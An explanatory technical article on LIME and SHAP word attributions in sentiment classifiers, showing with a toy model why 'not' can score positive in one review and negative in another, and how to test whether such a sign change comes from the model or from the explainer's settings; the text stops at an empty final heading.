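# Why the same word gets opposite scores in LIME explanations of different sentences

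## What is a local explanation, and what did LIME say about the word "not"?

A sentiment classifier takes a piece of text and returns the probability that the text expresses a positive opinion. Mathematically, it is a function f from sentences to numbers between 0 and 1. If f("This movie is not bad") is 0.9, the prediction is "positive". The best sentiment classifiers are large neural networks, and a person can't tell from the numbers inside them which words mattered. Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations (LIME), a method from 2016, partly solves this problem. It explains one prediction at a time, giving each word in the sentence a positive number if the word's presence raised the probability and a negative number if it lowered it. In 2018, LIME's inventors published an example in which "not" got a positive number in one short film review and a negative number in another, although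 the classifier and the method were the same.

A local explanation describes why a model made one particular prediction. A global explanation would describe how the model behaves on any input, which for a large network is usually too complex for a person to understand. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, the paper that introduced LIME, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) therefore asked only that an explanation match the model's behaviour "in the vicinity of the instance being predicted". They warned that a feature that matters a great deal in general may not matter in a given case, and vice versa. Their first example is a model that predicts flu. The explanation lists sneezing and headache as evidence for flu and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it, and a doctor can compare that list with medical knowledge before trusting the prediction. The list applies only to this patient, and headache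 may affect the prediction for the next patient differently.

The signed number that a word receives is its attribution. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, describe attribution as dividing the credit or blame for a single prediction among the features of the input. An attribution always refers to one output of the model. With two classes, the probability of "negative" is 1 − f, so explaining that output instead of "positive" gives the same numbers with every sign reversed. The sign change in the 2018 example is interesting because it happens while the output stays fixed at "positive".

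### How LIME explains one sentence

*An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2021) describes the procedure as the public software runs it. The sentence "This movie is not bad" has only five distinct words, so the procedure can be followed by hand.

LIME starts by making altered copies of the sentence. For each copy, it chooses how many words to delete, with every number from one to five equally likely, and then chooses those words at random. If a word occurs several times in a text, LIME deletes all its occurrences together. This rule for making copies is called the perturbation distribution. LIME records each copy as a row with a one for each word kept and a zero for each word deleted, so "This movie is bad", which is missing "not", becomes (1, 1, 1, 0, 1). By default, LIME makes 5,000 copies. Since a five-word sentence has only 31 different copies with at least one word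 missing, each of them turns up many times.

Next, LIME runs the classifier on every copy and records the probability it returns. LIME uses the model in no other way, so it works with any classifier that returns a probability. This is why its name includes "model-agnostic".

The copies do not all count equally. LIME gives each one a weight that depends only on the share t of words deleted:

weight = exp( −(1 − √(1 − t))² / (2ν²) )

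Here ν is the bandwidth, the setting that fixes how quickly copies lose weight as more words go. Its default is 0.25, and Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose it. For the five-word sentence the formula gives these values:

| Words deleted | One such copy | Weight at the default bandwidth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | This movie is bad | 0.91 |
| 2 | movie not bad | 0.67 |
| 3 | movie bad | 0.34 |
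| 4 | not | 0.09 |
| 5 | (empty text) | 0.0003 |

In LIME, "local" refers to a sentence's neighbourhood, which consists of fragments of that sentence. A fragment is near if it keeps most of the sentence's words. The neighbourhood doesn't include other sentences a reviewer might write about the same film.

The last step is to fit a simple model to the results. LIME looks for a weighted sum

g(z) = β₀ + β₁z₁ + β₂z₂ + … + β₅z₅

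where each z is the one or zero for a word, and chooses the β's that make the squared differences between g and the classifier's probabilities as small as possible, counting each copy by its weight. The software adds a penalty on large coefficients, which Mardaoui and Garreau show to be negligible with 5,000 copies and a few dozen words. The fitted sum g is the surrogate model, and the coefficient on "not" is the attribution of "not". If it came out at 0.4, then among the nearby copies the presence of "not" would go with a probability about 0.4 higher, after the fit has allowed for the other words. Mardaoui and Garreau also derive an exact expression for the values on which the coefficients settle.

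Users normally see only the few largest coefficients, because the 2016 paper capped the number of words in an explanation to keep it readable. Li and Lee (2023), in *Explanations for ML Models*, a set of course slides from Duke University, work through a toy run on the comment "You are a very nice person" with a cap of three words. The output contains only the words and their scores, "nice" 0.96, "very" 0.56 and "you" 0.43. It doesn't describe the texts to which the scores apply.

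SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is the best-known alternative. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, took the idea from game theory, where Shapley values divide a payoff among players who earned it together. To score a word, SHAP adds it to a set of the other words and measures how much the model's output changes. The word's attribution is a weighted average of that change over all possible sets. For the text "not bad", if missing words are simply dropped, the value of "not" is the mean of f("not") − f(empty text) and f("not bad") − f("bad"). The values of all the words add up exactly to the difference between the prediction and a baseline output, which LIME's coefficients need not do. Lundberg and Lee also showed that LIME's regression yields Shapley values under a particular set of weights, which count a copy with one word left as much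 as a copy with one word missing.

Both methods are still used on text. Sarpong and Commey (July 2026) call feature attribution one of the dominant interfaces between complex models and their users. *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (September 2026), which examines how LIME and SHAP displays appear in right-to-left languages, attributes LIME's lasting popularity to its working with any model and running faster than exact SHAP. The speed matters because the number of word sets doubles with each additional word, so a twenty-word sentence has more than a million.

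### The two film reviews

The classifier in the 2018 example was a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which processes a sentence one word at a time and carries an internal state forward, so an earlier word can alter the effect of a later one. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, trained theirs to predict the sentiment of reviews from sentence embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. Nobody could have read the effect of a word directly from these numbers, so an outside method like LIME was useful.

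The LSTM classified "This movie is not bad." as positive, and LIME gave "not" a positive attribution. Li and Lee give the second review as "This movie is not very good". The LSTM classified that review as negative, and LIME gave "not" a negative attribution.

Ribeiro and colleagues wrote that both explanations "are computed to be locally accurate", and they accepted the negative sign in the second review as true of the model rather than presenting this as a malfunction. Their complaint was that someone who had studied the first explanation might well expect "not" to push towards "positive" again in the second review, and would be wrong. The first explanation does not prevent that mistake because it does not show which sentences it holds for. A list of coefficients for one sentence cannot answer the question they left open, "when does 'not' have a positive influence on sentiment?"

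An explanation "computed to be locally accurate" can still be inaccurate, because LIME finds the weighted sum with the smallest error on the copies, and that error may be large. The 2016 paper acknowledged that if a model is strongly non-linear even close to the sentence, there may be no faithful weighted sum to find. It suggested measuring the fit on the copies and showing users the result. Two years later the same three researchers objected that LIME explanations "give no indication of how faithful they are", so users were evidently still not being shown that measurement.

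To make its copies, the 2018 paper uses a perturbation distribution that replaces words with random words of the same part of speech, favouring words of similar meaning, instead of deleting them. Each copy therefore keeps its length and still makes sense. Measuring what "not" contributes then means comparing sentences that contain "not" with sentences that contain some other word in its place, which is different from comparing "This movie is not bad" with "This movie is bad".

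This concern is not limited to negation. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) had raised it earlier in a workshop paper, *Nothing Else Matters*, using a model that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They wrote that LIME gave some insight into why the model placed one person below that threshold, but that it was unclear whether the insight applied to anyone else. The film reviews illustrate the problem more vividly because every reader of English knows that the effect of "not" depends on what follows it.

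In the retelling on Alibi's *Anchors* page, part of the documentation for a software library that explains models, LIME interprets "not" as positive or negative depending on the sentence, so the change of sign comes from LIME. In the original account, the change comes from the LSTM, and LIME's failing is that it doesn't show how far each explanation applies. LIME's two scores for "not" alone can't show which description is right, because a change in the model's behaviour and a side effect of the fitting procedure would look the same in a list of coefficients.

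### Other ways in which explanations conflict

An attribution depends on the classifier, the sentence, the explanation method and its settings, and the random copies that the method draws. In the "not" example, the scores differ because the sentences differ. Much of the criticism of LIME concerns cases where the sentence stays the same and something else varies, and those cases need different remedies.

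Each run of LIME draws its own random copies of the sentence, so two runs on the same sentence can give different coefficients. The 2016 paper predicted that the weights would make the method "fairly robust to sampling noise", while *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* refers to documented instability across repeated runs. Mardaoui and Garreau proved that the coefficients settle on fixed values as the number of copies grows, but their guarantee is loose. The number of copies it requires rises with the ninth power of the number of distinct words, and another factor in it is about 10⁶⁹ at the default bandwidth. The theorem therefore shows that the noise eventually fades, but not whether 5,000 copies are enough.

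Sampling noise is unlikely to cause opposite signs in reviews of five or six words, at least when LIME deletes words instead of replacing them. If LIME makes 5,000 copies of "This movie is not bad" by deleting words, each of the 31 possible variants should appear about 100 times or more, so two runs will give nearly the same scores. Sampling noise is a serious problem for long texts, because a review with 40 distinct words has about a trillion variants and any run samples only a tiny fraction of them.

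Explanation methods also disagree with one another about the same prediction. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of one prediction was below 0.5 (1 would mean that both ranked the features in the same order). Methods can disagree even when the model is simple. *Comparing Feature Importance and Rule Extraction for Interpretability on Text Data* (2022) compared LIME with the if-then rules of the 2018 paper, using classifiers simple enough that the right answer was known. One of them returned "positive" exactly when a review contained both "very" and "good". When "very" occurred five times instead of four, a word dropped out of the rule, although the classifier's logic had not changed. LIME deletes all occurrences of a word together, so the extra "very" does not affect its explanation of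 this classifier.

Finally, two models can treat the same text differently, and then their explanations should differ. The original LIME paper explained how two competing classifiers decided whether a document was about Christianity or atheism. The explanations made it easy to see that the classifier with the higher validation accuracy was actually much worse. A support vector machine, an older type of classifier, reached 94% accuracy on held-out documents while relying on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from newsgroup headers. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, 99% of them in the atheism class. This kind of conflict is the most useful thing the explanations offer someone choosing between the two classifiers, and it is not a defect in them.

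## Why can the same word get opposite scores in two sentences?

If every output of a classifier is known, the scores that LIME gives its words can be compared with what the classifier actually does. The following classifier is invented for that purpose. It accepts six texts, one of them empty, and returns these probabilities that the text is positive:

| Text | Output |
|---|---|
| (no words) | 0.50 |
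| not | 0.40 |
| bad | 0.10 |
| good | 0.90 |
| not bad | 0.85 |
| not good | 0.15 |

In this toy model, negation works roughly as it does in English. On its own, "not" lowers the output slightly, from 0.50 to 0.40. It has a much larger effect next to an adjective, raising the output from 0.10 to 0.85 when added to "bad" and lowering it from 0.90 to 0.15 when added to "good".

### Scoring "not" by hand

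Deleting words from "not bad" can produce only "not", "bad" and the empty text. A surrogate model can therefore be fitted to four texts, including the original. If all four count equally, a word's least-squares coefficient is the mean output of the two texts that contain it minus the mean output of the two that don't. LIME's own weights are different, and their effect on the numbers comes later.

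"not" in "not bad": (0.40 + 0.85)/2 − (0.50 + 0.10)/2 = 0.625 − 0.300 = **+0.325**

"not" in "not good": (0.40 + 0.15)/2 − (0.50 + 0.90)/2 = 0.275 − 0.700 = **−0.425**

The score for "not" changes sign because the model responds to the word differently in the two sentences. The model, the output and the procedure are the same in both cases, and there are no random copies, so sampling noise plays no part.

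The adjectives get less intuitive scores. In "not bad", the word "bad" receives +0.025. In a review consisting only of "bad", it would receive −0.40, the amount by which it lowers the output on its own, so "bad" changes sign too. The classifier handles "not bad" correctly, although the small positive score on "bad" might make someone suspect that it is broken.

SHAP gives "not" the same scores. Adding "not" changes the output by −0.10 for the empty text and by +0.75 for "bad", so its score in "not bad" is the mean, +0.325. Adding it to "good" changes the output by −0.75, so its score in "not good" is −0.425. For a two-word text, the Shapley value and the equal-weight coefficient are always equal because both average the same two differences.

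However, only SHAP's numbers add up to the prediction: 0.50 + 0.325 + 0.025 = 0.85. The least-squares fit also estimates the intercept, at 0.2875, and its total is only 0.6375.

### The condition for a sign change

Let a be the effect of "not" on its own, f("not") − f(empty text), which is −0.10 in the toy model. The interaction between "not" and another word x is whatever the two separate effects leave unexplained:

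I = f("not x") − f("not") − f(x) + f(empty text)

For "bad" this is 0.85 − 0.40 − 0.10 + 0.50 = +0.85, and for "good" it is 0.15 − 0.40 − 0.90 + 0.50 = −0.65. Adding "not" to the empty text changes the output by a, and adding it to x changes the output by a + I. The score is the average of the two:

score of "not" = a + I/2

This gives a score of −0.10 + 0.425 = +0.325 beside "bad" and −0.10 − 0.325 = −0.425 beside "good". The score is positive when I is greater than −2a and negative when it is less, so a word changes sign between two such texts exactly when −2a lies between its two interactions. In the toy model, −2a is 0.20, which lies between −0.65 and +0.85.

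"Not" can get opposite scores even when its interactions with the two adjectives have the same sign. If they were +0.30 and +0.10, "not" would score +0.05 in one text and −0.05 in the other. Interactions with opposite signs can also produce scores with the same sign. For example, +0.15 and −0.65 would give −0.025 and −0.425. Adding "not" to the first adjective would then raise the output by 0.05, but "not" would still get a negative score because its effect on the empty text counts as much as its effect on the adjective.

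If a model is additive, so that its output is a sum of separate word effects, every interaction is zero. The score of "not" is then *a* in every sentence, whatever the sentence's length, and its sign can't change. *Computing SHAP Efficiently Using Model Structure Information* (2023) proves that adding a feature to an additive model changes the output by the same amount whatever other features are present. Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, show that Shapley values recover the separate effects in such a model exactly. Their theorem depends on how the explainer treats missing features. If it fills them in with values that usually accompany the remaining ones, the features must also be statistically independent. Simply deleting words from an additive model doesn't require this independence.

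Some interactions between words cannot reverse the sign of a score. Logistic regression, a simple classifier, adds up one fixed number per word and converts the total into a probability with an S-shaped curve. The curve creates interactions because the same addition changes the probability less near 0 or 1 than near 0.5. But the curve always rises, so a word with a negative number lowers the probability in every context. If a logistic regression matched the toy model on the empty text and the three single words, it would return 0.07 for "not bad" and 0.86 for "not good". The equal-weight scores of "not" would both be negative, at −0.066 in "not bad" and −0.071 in "not good". A sign change like the one in the two film reviews requires a model in which one word can reverse the direction of another word's effect.

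Research suggests that current language models do combine the words in this way. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) reports that in the early and middle layers, attention, the mechanism that passes information between words, moves the representation of "not" to the position of the negated word, and that the later layers play little role. It concludes that addition alone cannot explain how the models understand negation.

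### Sentences with more than two words

In a longer sentence, "not" can interact with several individual words and with groups of words. Bordt and von Luxburg give the general formula for its Shapley value, which is the effect of the word alone, plus half of each interaction with one other word, plus a third of each interaction with two others, and so on, because each interaction is split equally among its words. The score changes sign when these shares have the opposite sign to the word's own effect and outweigh it in one sentence but not in another.

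Bordt and von Luxburg conclude that a feature can take part in several interactions and still have an attribution of zero, if the interactions have different signs and cancel. They also conclude that individual Shapley values don't show whether they come from separate effects or from interactions. For example, the +0.325 for "not" could also have come from an additive model in which "not" always adds 0.325. That model would give "not" the same score in "not good", so a different score there would rule it out.

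*Computing SHAP Efficiently Using Model Structure Information* shows that if a model has interactions between pairs of words but none between larger groups, a word's Shapley value is the average of just two differences, however many words there are. For "not" in "This movie is not bad", these can be the effect of adding it to the empty text and the effect of adding it to "This movie is bad". "Not" gets a positive score if the sum of the two effects is positive, which is the same rule as for a two-word sentence.

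"This movie is not very good" may well involve a three-word interaction, since "very" strengthens "good" and "not" acts on the combination. Explanation methods divide such an interaction differently. A Shapley value gives each word a third. The formulas that Mardaoui and Garreau derived for LIME give each word about three tenths in a long text, if the bandwidth is very large. *What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021) reports a share of about a quarter for the image version, where LIME hides patches of a picture instead of deleting words. For pairs, all three methods give half. LIME and SHAP scores can therefore differ in size, and in a close case in sign, even without sampling noise.

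### What the surrogate model gets wrong

The surrogate model for "not bad" matches none of the four texts to which it was fitted:

| Text | Toy model | Surrogate model |
|---|---|---|
| (no words) | 0.50 | 0.2875 |
| not | 0.40 | 0.6125 |
| bad | 0.10 | 0.3125 |
| not bad | 0.85 | 0.6375 |

Each value is off by 0.2125, a quarter of the interaction. A weighted sum cannot represent an effect that appears only when both words are present, so least squares spreads the error evenly over the four texts. For the sentence being explained, the surrogate gives 0.6375 where the model gives 0.85. Both scores fall in the positive class, so checking only the predicted class would miss the discrepancy. The surrogate also scores "not" on its own as positive, at 0.6125, which contradicts the model.

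A common measure of fit is R², the share of the variation in the outputs that the surrogate reproduces. It is 0.37 for "not bad" and 0.64 for "not good". According to the documentation of lime, the public software package, the function that fits the surrogate returns R² along with the coefficients and the surrogate's prediction for the sentence. A user who looked up R² would learn that the weighted sum is a poor copy of the model here, but not that the missing part is an interaction between "not" and "bad".

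More copies can't reduce this error, because the toy calculation already uses every possible copy and no weighted sum fits the four outputs better. In *Explaining the Explainer*, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) reached a similar conclusion about LIME's version for tables of numbers, finding that the surrogate's local error is generally bounded away from zero. A coefficient's sign can still be informative when the fit is poor. The +0.325 correctly shows that "not" raises the output on average over the four texts, although it does so in only one of the two possible comparisons.

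### What LIME's formulas predict for real text

Real reviews have more than two words, and LIME does not count their copies equally. Mardaoui and Garreau's exact expression for the coefficients covers this general case. One of its consequences is that explanations add up: if a model is the sum of two parts, its LIME coefficients are the sums of the coefficients for the parts. The toy model has four parts:

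f = 0.50 − 0.10 × [not] − 0.40 × [bad] + 0.85 × [not and bad]

Each bracket is 1 if the words in it are present and 0 otherwise. The constant contributes nothing to any word's score. The −0.10 goes entirely to "not" and the −0.40 entirely to "bad". Only the 0.85 has to be divided, and how LIME divides it depends on its sampler and weights.

LIME's sampler randomly picks how many words to delete, then which ones, so whether one word survives in a copy is linked to whether another does. A copy that has kept one particular word has probably lost few words overall, which makes it more likely to have kept any other given word too. In a long text, a given word survives in about half of the copies. Two given words both survive in about a third of them, compared with a quarter if each word's survival depended on a separate coin toss.

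The formula becomes readable when the bandwidth is so large that all copies weigh the same. For a text with many distinct words, it is approximately:

score of a word ≈ 3 × (mean output of the copies that keep the word − typical mean for the other words)

Each word in the text has a mean output over the copies that keep it, and the "typical mean" is the average of these means. The factor of 3 corrects for the sampler. For example, suppose a model returns 1 whenever "not" is present and 0 otherwise. The copies that keep "not" have a mean of 1. Those that keep some other word have a mean of about 2/3, since "not" survives in two thirds of them. Three times the difference is 1, which is the true effect of "not".

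The same formula gives the toy scores if "not" and "bad" appear in a long review whose other words don't affect the model's output. The copies that keep "not" then have a mean output of 0.700, and the typical mean is 0.592. The score is three times the difference, or +0.325. With "good" in place of "bad", the two means are 0.233 and 0.375, and the score is −0.425. The equal-weight calculation on four short texts therefore gives the scores LIME would produce in such a review at a very large bandwidth.

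Often the context changes only the size of a score. Mardaoui and Garreau's main example is a model that returns 1 if a review contains "food", or if it contains both "about" and "everything". Under their formulas, "about" scores 0.5 in a long review that contains "everything" but not "food". If the review also contains "food", the score of "about" falls to 0.2, because "food" alone is enough for the model to return 1. "About" never lowers this model's output, and its score stays positive. The formulas' predictions closely matched the results of 100 runs of LIME at its default settings on a restaurant review with 35 distinct words.

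### Linear models

The other case that Mardaoui and Garreau solved is a linear model on TF-IDF weights (term frequency–inverse document frequency), a traditional way to turn a text into numbers. A word's weight is its number of occurrences in the text, multiplied by a factor that is larger for words that few documents contain. The weights of a text are then scaled so that their squares add up to 1. The model multiplies each weight by a fixed coefficient and adds the results. For large bandwidths and texts with many words, none of them dominant, they found that

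score of a word ≈ 1.36 × the model's coefficient × the word's TF-IDF weight

A word with a coefficient of −0.5 and a weight of 0.3 would therefore score about −0.20. The constant is 1.36 because the scaling increases the weights of the remaining words after each deletion. It would be 1 if those weights stayed the same. The approximation fitted well in 100 runs on a review with 29 distinct words, even though the runs used the default bandwidth and the derivation assumes a very large one.

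TF-IDF weights are never negative, so a word's score has the same sign as its coefficient. The model has only one coefficient for "not", though the word's weight, and therefore the size of its score, may vary between reviews. If a classifier of long reviews showed a sign change as large as the one in the toy model, that would be strong evidence that it is not this type of model.

In very short texts the formula's error terms are no longer small, and a word's score can change sign even if the model is linear. Suppose "not" has a coefficient of −0.1, "bad" −1 and "good" +1, and all three have equal weights before scaling. The model's output is −1 for "bad" and −0.78 for "not bad", because the scaling divides the sum of −1.1 by √2. Adding "not" raises the output because it reduces the weight of "bad". If the output for an empty text is 0, the equal-weight score of "not" is +0.06 beside "bad"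 and −0.23 beside "good".

This change of sign describes the model accurately, since "not" raises one output and lowers the other. But the model does not capture negation. Any other word with the same small coefficient would have had the same effect, and the output for "not bad" is still strongly negative. A sign change shows that a word's effect depends on its context, but finding out how requires looking at the outputs themselves.

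*Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) later extended the theory to a classifier built on attention. It derived a formula for LIME's coefficients that matched runs at the default settings very closely. A word's coefficient is approximately a multiple of its attention weight plus a constant, and it also depends on the model's last layer. Some researchers use attention weights themselves as explanations, but these weights leave out the last layer. They are also never negative, so they could not have shown on their own that "not" has opposite effects in different sentences.

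### How the default weights change the toy numbers

If the toy model ignores "This", "movie" and "is" in "This movie is not bad", Mardaoui and Garreau's exact formula at the default bandwidth gives "not" about 0.654 of the interaction instead of half, because copies that contain both "not" and "bad" have more influence on the fit. The score of "not" becomes −0.10 + 0.654 × 0.85 = +0.456. In "This movie is not good" it becomes −0.10 − 0.654 × 0.65 = −0.525, so both scores move further from zero.

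LIME gives nonzero scores to the three words that the model doesn't use. Each gets about −0.04 in the review with "bad" and +0.03 in the one with "good". Mardaoui and Garreau could not prove that LIME for text gives such words a score of zero.

For the two-word text alone, the default settings give the original a weight of 1, each one-word copy a weight of 0.50, and the empty text a weight of 0.0003. If each text appeared once, the surrogate could fit the first three almost perfectly because the empty text has so little weight. The score of "not" would then be nearly the full effect of adding it to the adjective, +0.75 or −0.75.

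But the sampler always deletes at least one word. The lime package puts the original sentence in the first row of its data, so among 5,000 rows the full text "not bad" appears once and the empty text about 2,500 times. The empty texts have a combined weight of about 0.84, close to the weight of the original. With these weights, the scores go back to +0.36 and −0.45. The penalty on large coefficients, which hardly matters in a long text, then shrinks them further, to about +0.25 and −0.35.

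| Text and settings | "not" with "bad" | "not" with "good" |
|---|---|---|
| Two words, every text counted equally | +0.325 | −0.425 |
| Five words, default weights | +0.456 | −0.525 |
| Two words, default weights, every text once | +0.75 | −0.75 |
| Two words, all default settings | +0.25 | −0.35 |

The signs are the same in every row, but the positive score varies by a factor of three even though the model stays the same. The score of 0.456 for "not" beside "bad" therefore depends partly on how the explainer made and weighted its copies of the sentence. The signs don't change here because the interactions are large. When a word's score is closer to zero, changing the bandwidth alone can reverse its sign.

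### Two sentences, two neighbourhoods

LIME's copies are fragments of one sentence, so the neighbourhoods of "not bad" and "not good" share only "not" and the empty text. The toy model's outputs for those two texts are the same in both fits, so the difference between +0.325 and −0.425 comes entirely from the texts that contain "bad" or "good".

The two film reviews also share only some of their versions. "This movie is not bad" has 32 versions, counting the full sentence and the empty text, and "This movie is not very good" has 64. The 16 they share use only the words "This", "movie", "is" and "not", so none contains the word that "not" modifies.

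LIME therefore never compares "not bad" with "not good", which would show most directly how the effect of "not" depends on the adjective. The toy model's outputs for those two texts differ by 0.70. Each explanation averages the effect of "not" over fragments of one sentence, so the two averages can have opposite signs without contradicting each other. They conflict only if someone reads +0.325 as the effect of "not" in general.

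Merging the neighbourhoods would not produce a better single score. If we fit one weighted sum to all six texts of the toy model, weighting the texts equally, the coefficient of "not" is the average of its three effects: −0.10 on the empty text, +0.75 on "bad" and −0.75 on "good". The average, −0.03, makes "not" look almost irrelevant, although it reverses the model's prediction for both adjectives.

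## When does a change of sign come from the explainer instead of the model?

Four of the classifier's outputs are enough for a first test of a sign change. For the two film reviews, these are the probabilities for "This movie is not bad", "This movie is bad", "This movie is not very good" and "This movie is very good". If removing "not" lowers the probability in the first review and raises it in the second, the word has opposite effects in the classifier itself. If removing it moves both probabilities in the same direction but LIME still gives "not" opposite signs, one of those signs depends on shorter fragments such as "movie not" and on how LIME chose and weighted them.

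The four outputs can't show which part of LIME is responsible, so the causes within the method need separate tests. *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025), a survey of LIME's problems and proposed solutions, notes that users can't tell which part of the process makes an explanation vary.

### Bandwidth

Mardaoui and Garreau explained one prediction repeatedly, changing only the bandwidth. The word "came" received a negative score at a bandwidth of about 0.1 and a positive one above 0.2. The default of 0.25 is not far above where the sign changes, and they wrote that this default "does not seem satisfactory in many respects". Garreau and von Luxburg had seen the same effect in the tabular-data version of LIME.

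An interaction is enough to produce such a reversal. Suppose a word raises the output by 0.10 on its own but lowers it by 0.08 when a certain other word is present, so that the interaction between the two is −0.18. In a five-word sentence whose other words don't matter, LIME's score for the word is 0.10 plus a share of the interaction. The share depends on the bandwidth, and Mardaoui and Garreau's formula gives these values:

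| Bandwidth | Share of the interaction | Score of the word |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.86 | −0.055 |
| 0.25 (default) | 0.65 | −0.018 |
| 0.5 | 0.53 | +0.005 |
| Very large | 0.45 | +0.019 |

At a small bandwidth, LIME gives nearly all the weight to copies of the sentence that are missing a single word. Most of these contain the other word, so the score moves towards −0.08, the word's effect in the full sentence. At a large bandwidth, short fragments count as much as long ones, and the positive effect the word has on its own outweighs the rest. Both scores are correct averages of the same model's behaviour over different mixtures of fragments.

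To test for this, a practitioner can refit the surrogate model at several bandwidths, such as 0.1, 0.25, 0.5 and 1. The bandwidth affects only the weights, so the test can reuse the same copies and classifier outputs. (The lime package multiplies distances by 100, so 0.25 appears there as 25.) If "not" stays positive in one review and negative in the other at every setting, the bandwidth did not cause the sign change. If the sign changes within that range, a single score is misleading, and the effect of removing the word from the full sentence is more informative.

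Always choosing a small bandwidth would make the scores better reflect the model's behavior near the full sentence, but it would also make them noisier. In a long text, about half of LIME's copies are missing at least half of the words. A copy missing exactly half has a weight of 0.50 at the default bandwidth and 0.014 at a bandwidth of 0.1, so at the smaller bandwidth about half of the copies contribute almost nothing.

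### Too few copies

For short sentences, a practitioner can eliminate sampling noise. A sentence with 12 distinct words has 4,096 versions, fewer than the 5,000 copies LIME makes by default. If the practitioner runs the classifier once on every version and weights each by how often LIME would have drawn it, the result is the scores LIME would reach with unlimited copies.

Longer texts have too many versions for this, so a practical test is to repeat the explanation with different random seeds. A hundred runs, the number Mardaoui and Garreau used, work well. If "not" is positive in 98 of 100 runs, sampling noise is not responsible for its sign. If it is positive in 60 and negative in 40, the sign from any single run is nearly arbitrary. The spread of the scores shrinks with the square root of the number of copies, so halving it takes four times as many copies.

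*Green LIME* (2025) identifies this instability as the most frequent criticism of LIME. Fixing the random seed makes an explanation repeatable, but no more accurate. If the first run gave "not" the wrong sign by chance, every later run with that seed will do the same. *Green LIME* instead chooses the altered inputs using the design of experiments, a branch of statistics about learning as much as possible from few measurements.

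Stable LIME scores can take too much computation to be practical. Dhaubhadel, Mohd-Yusof and colleagues (2025), in *Global explainability of a deep abstaining classifier*, studied a model that reads cancer pathology reports of up to 3,000 words. They had previously applied LIME to a few hundred reports and found that stable results took a great deal of computation. They switched to a method that multiplies each input by the model's gradient, which measures how strongly the output responds to small changes in that input. This method takes one or two seconds per report, and they used it on about 13,000 reports for each of two types of cancer.

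Several older variants of LIME try to reduce the noise. *LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) lists some of them: DLIME replaces random copies with deterministic ones, S-LIME uses hypothesis tests, BayLIME fits a Bayesian surrogate model, and GLIME and OptiLIME revise the sampling or the weights. A variant that removed all the noise would return the scores that LIME reaches with unlimited copies. In the toy model of the previous section, "not" would still have opposite signs beside "bad" and "good", because sampling noise did not cause the sign change.

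### Deleting words or replacing them

Whether an explainer deletes a word or replaces it can decide the sign of the word's score. Suppose a classifier returns 0.80 for "quite good", 0.90 for "good" and 0.15 for "not good". Deleting "quite" raises the output, so an explainer that deletes words gives "quite" a negative score. Replacing "quite" with "not" lowers the output by 0.65, so an explainer that makes this replacement gives "quite" a positive score. Two explanations are therefore comparable only if they use the same perturbation distribution. Explaining the same sentence both ways tests for this effect. If a word's sign changes, its score is meaningful only relative to the deletion or replacement used.

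There is no neutral test that shows which way is better. A common measure of an explanation's quality alters the highest-scoring words and records how far the prediction falls. Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, showed that the winner depends on the kind of alteration. They compared three methods on a sentiment classifier based on BERT, a widely used language model. Leave-one-out deletes a word and records the change in the output. Marg averages over likely replacements for the word. HEDGE splits the sentence into ever smaller groups of words and, to score a group, fills the rest of the sentence with meaningless padding. Higher numbers are better:

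| Method | Test deletes words | Test replaces words | Test pads words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | **0.541** | 0.378 | 0.935 |
| Marg | 0.477 | **0.391** | 0.928 |
| HEDGE | 0.466 | 0.324 | **0.978** |

Each attribution method scores best on the test that most resembles it. Ju and colleagues conclude that such a test measures how similar two attribution methods are and provides little evidence of faithfulness to the model. LIME also works by deleting words, so a good score on a deletion test can't establish whether it gave "not" the right sign.

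### Unnatural copies

LIME runs a sentiment classifier on text that nobody would write, unlike the text the classifier was trained on. For example, Mihaila and colleagues show "The movie was bad" becoming "movie bad". They argue that the classifier's outputs on such fragments are unreliable and add noise to LIME's fit.

The effect can also be systematic. Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah (2022), in *EXSUM*, examined SHAP scores for a sentiment classifier and found that common function words such as "the" and "of" tended to get positive scores. Masking a function word often makes a sentence ungrammatical, and the classifier gave more negative predictions to ungrammatical text, so these words scored as positive even though they express no opinion.

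A practitioner can test for this bias with sentences that express no opinion, such as "The film starts at eight in the main hall". If deleting random words from many of them lowers the average probability of "positive", the classifier penalises broken grammar, and small positive scores on function words mean little. The four-sentence test at the beginning of this section avoids this problem for "not". "This movie is bad" and "This movie is very good" are both grammatical, so broken grammar cannot explain the differences in probability between them and the original reviews.

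LIME-LLM is designed to make every copy fluent. It chooses which words to remove, then has a large language model (Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the main experiments) fill the gaps and leave the other words unchanged. It makes only 20 copies per sentence, and the language model is told to keep the predicted class in half of them and reverse it in the other half. Mihaila and colleagues compared the resulting scores with words that people had marked as important in 50 sentences from SST-2, a film review dataset. They measured the chance that a marked word scores higher than an unmarked one, so guessing gives 0.5. LIME reached 0.510 and LIME-LLM 0.681. An earlier method that let a language model paraphrase the whole sentence reached 0.439, which supports their decision to keep the remaining words fixed.

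This is good evidence that fluent copies bring explanations closer to human judgement, but weaker evidence about the model, since a classifier may rely on words that no person would mark. The gap between the two can be large. Ju and colleagues tested a model trained to answer multiple-choice questions about a passage, and it still gave its original answer in 64% of cases after they deleted the questions.

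The instructions to the language model could also affect the score of "not". In "This movie is not bad", a request to keep the class might produce "This movie is hardly bad". The classifier's output would barely change, and "not" would seem unimportant because "hardly" also negates "bad". A request to reverse the class might produce "This movie is really bad", which would give "not" a large positive score. The final score depends partly on the mix of these two kinds of copies. A sentence of 20 distinct words has 21 coefficients to fit, including the intercept, so with only 20 copies the penalty on large coefficients strongly influences the scores. Fluent copies solve one problem with LIME's perturbation distribution, but the scores still depend on how the explainer makes its copies.

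### Repeated words

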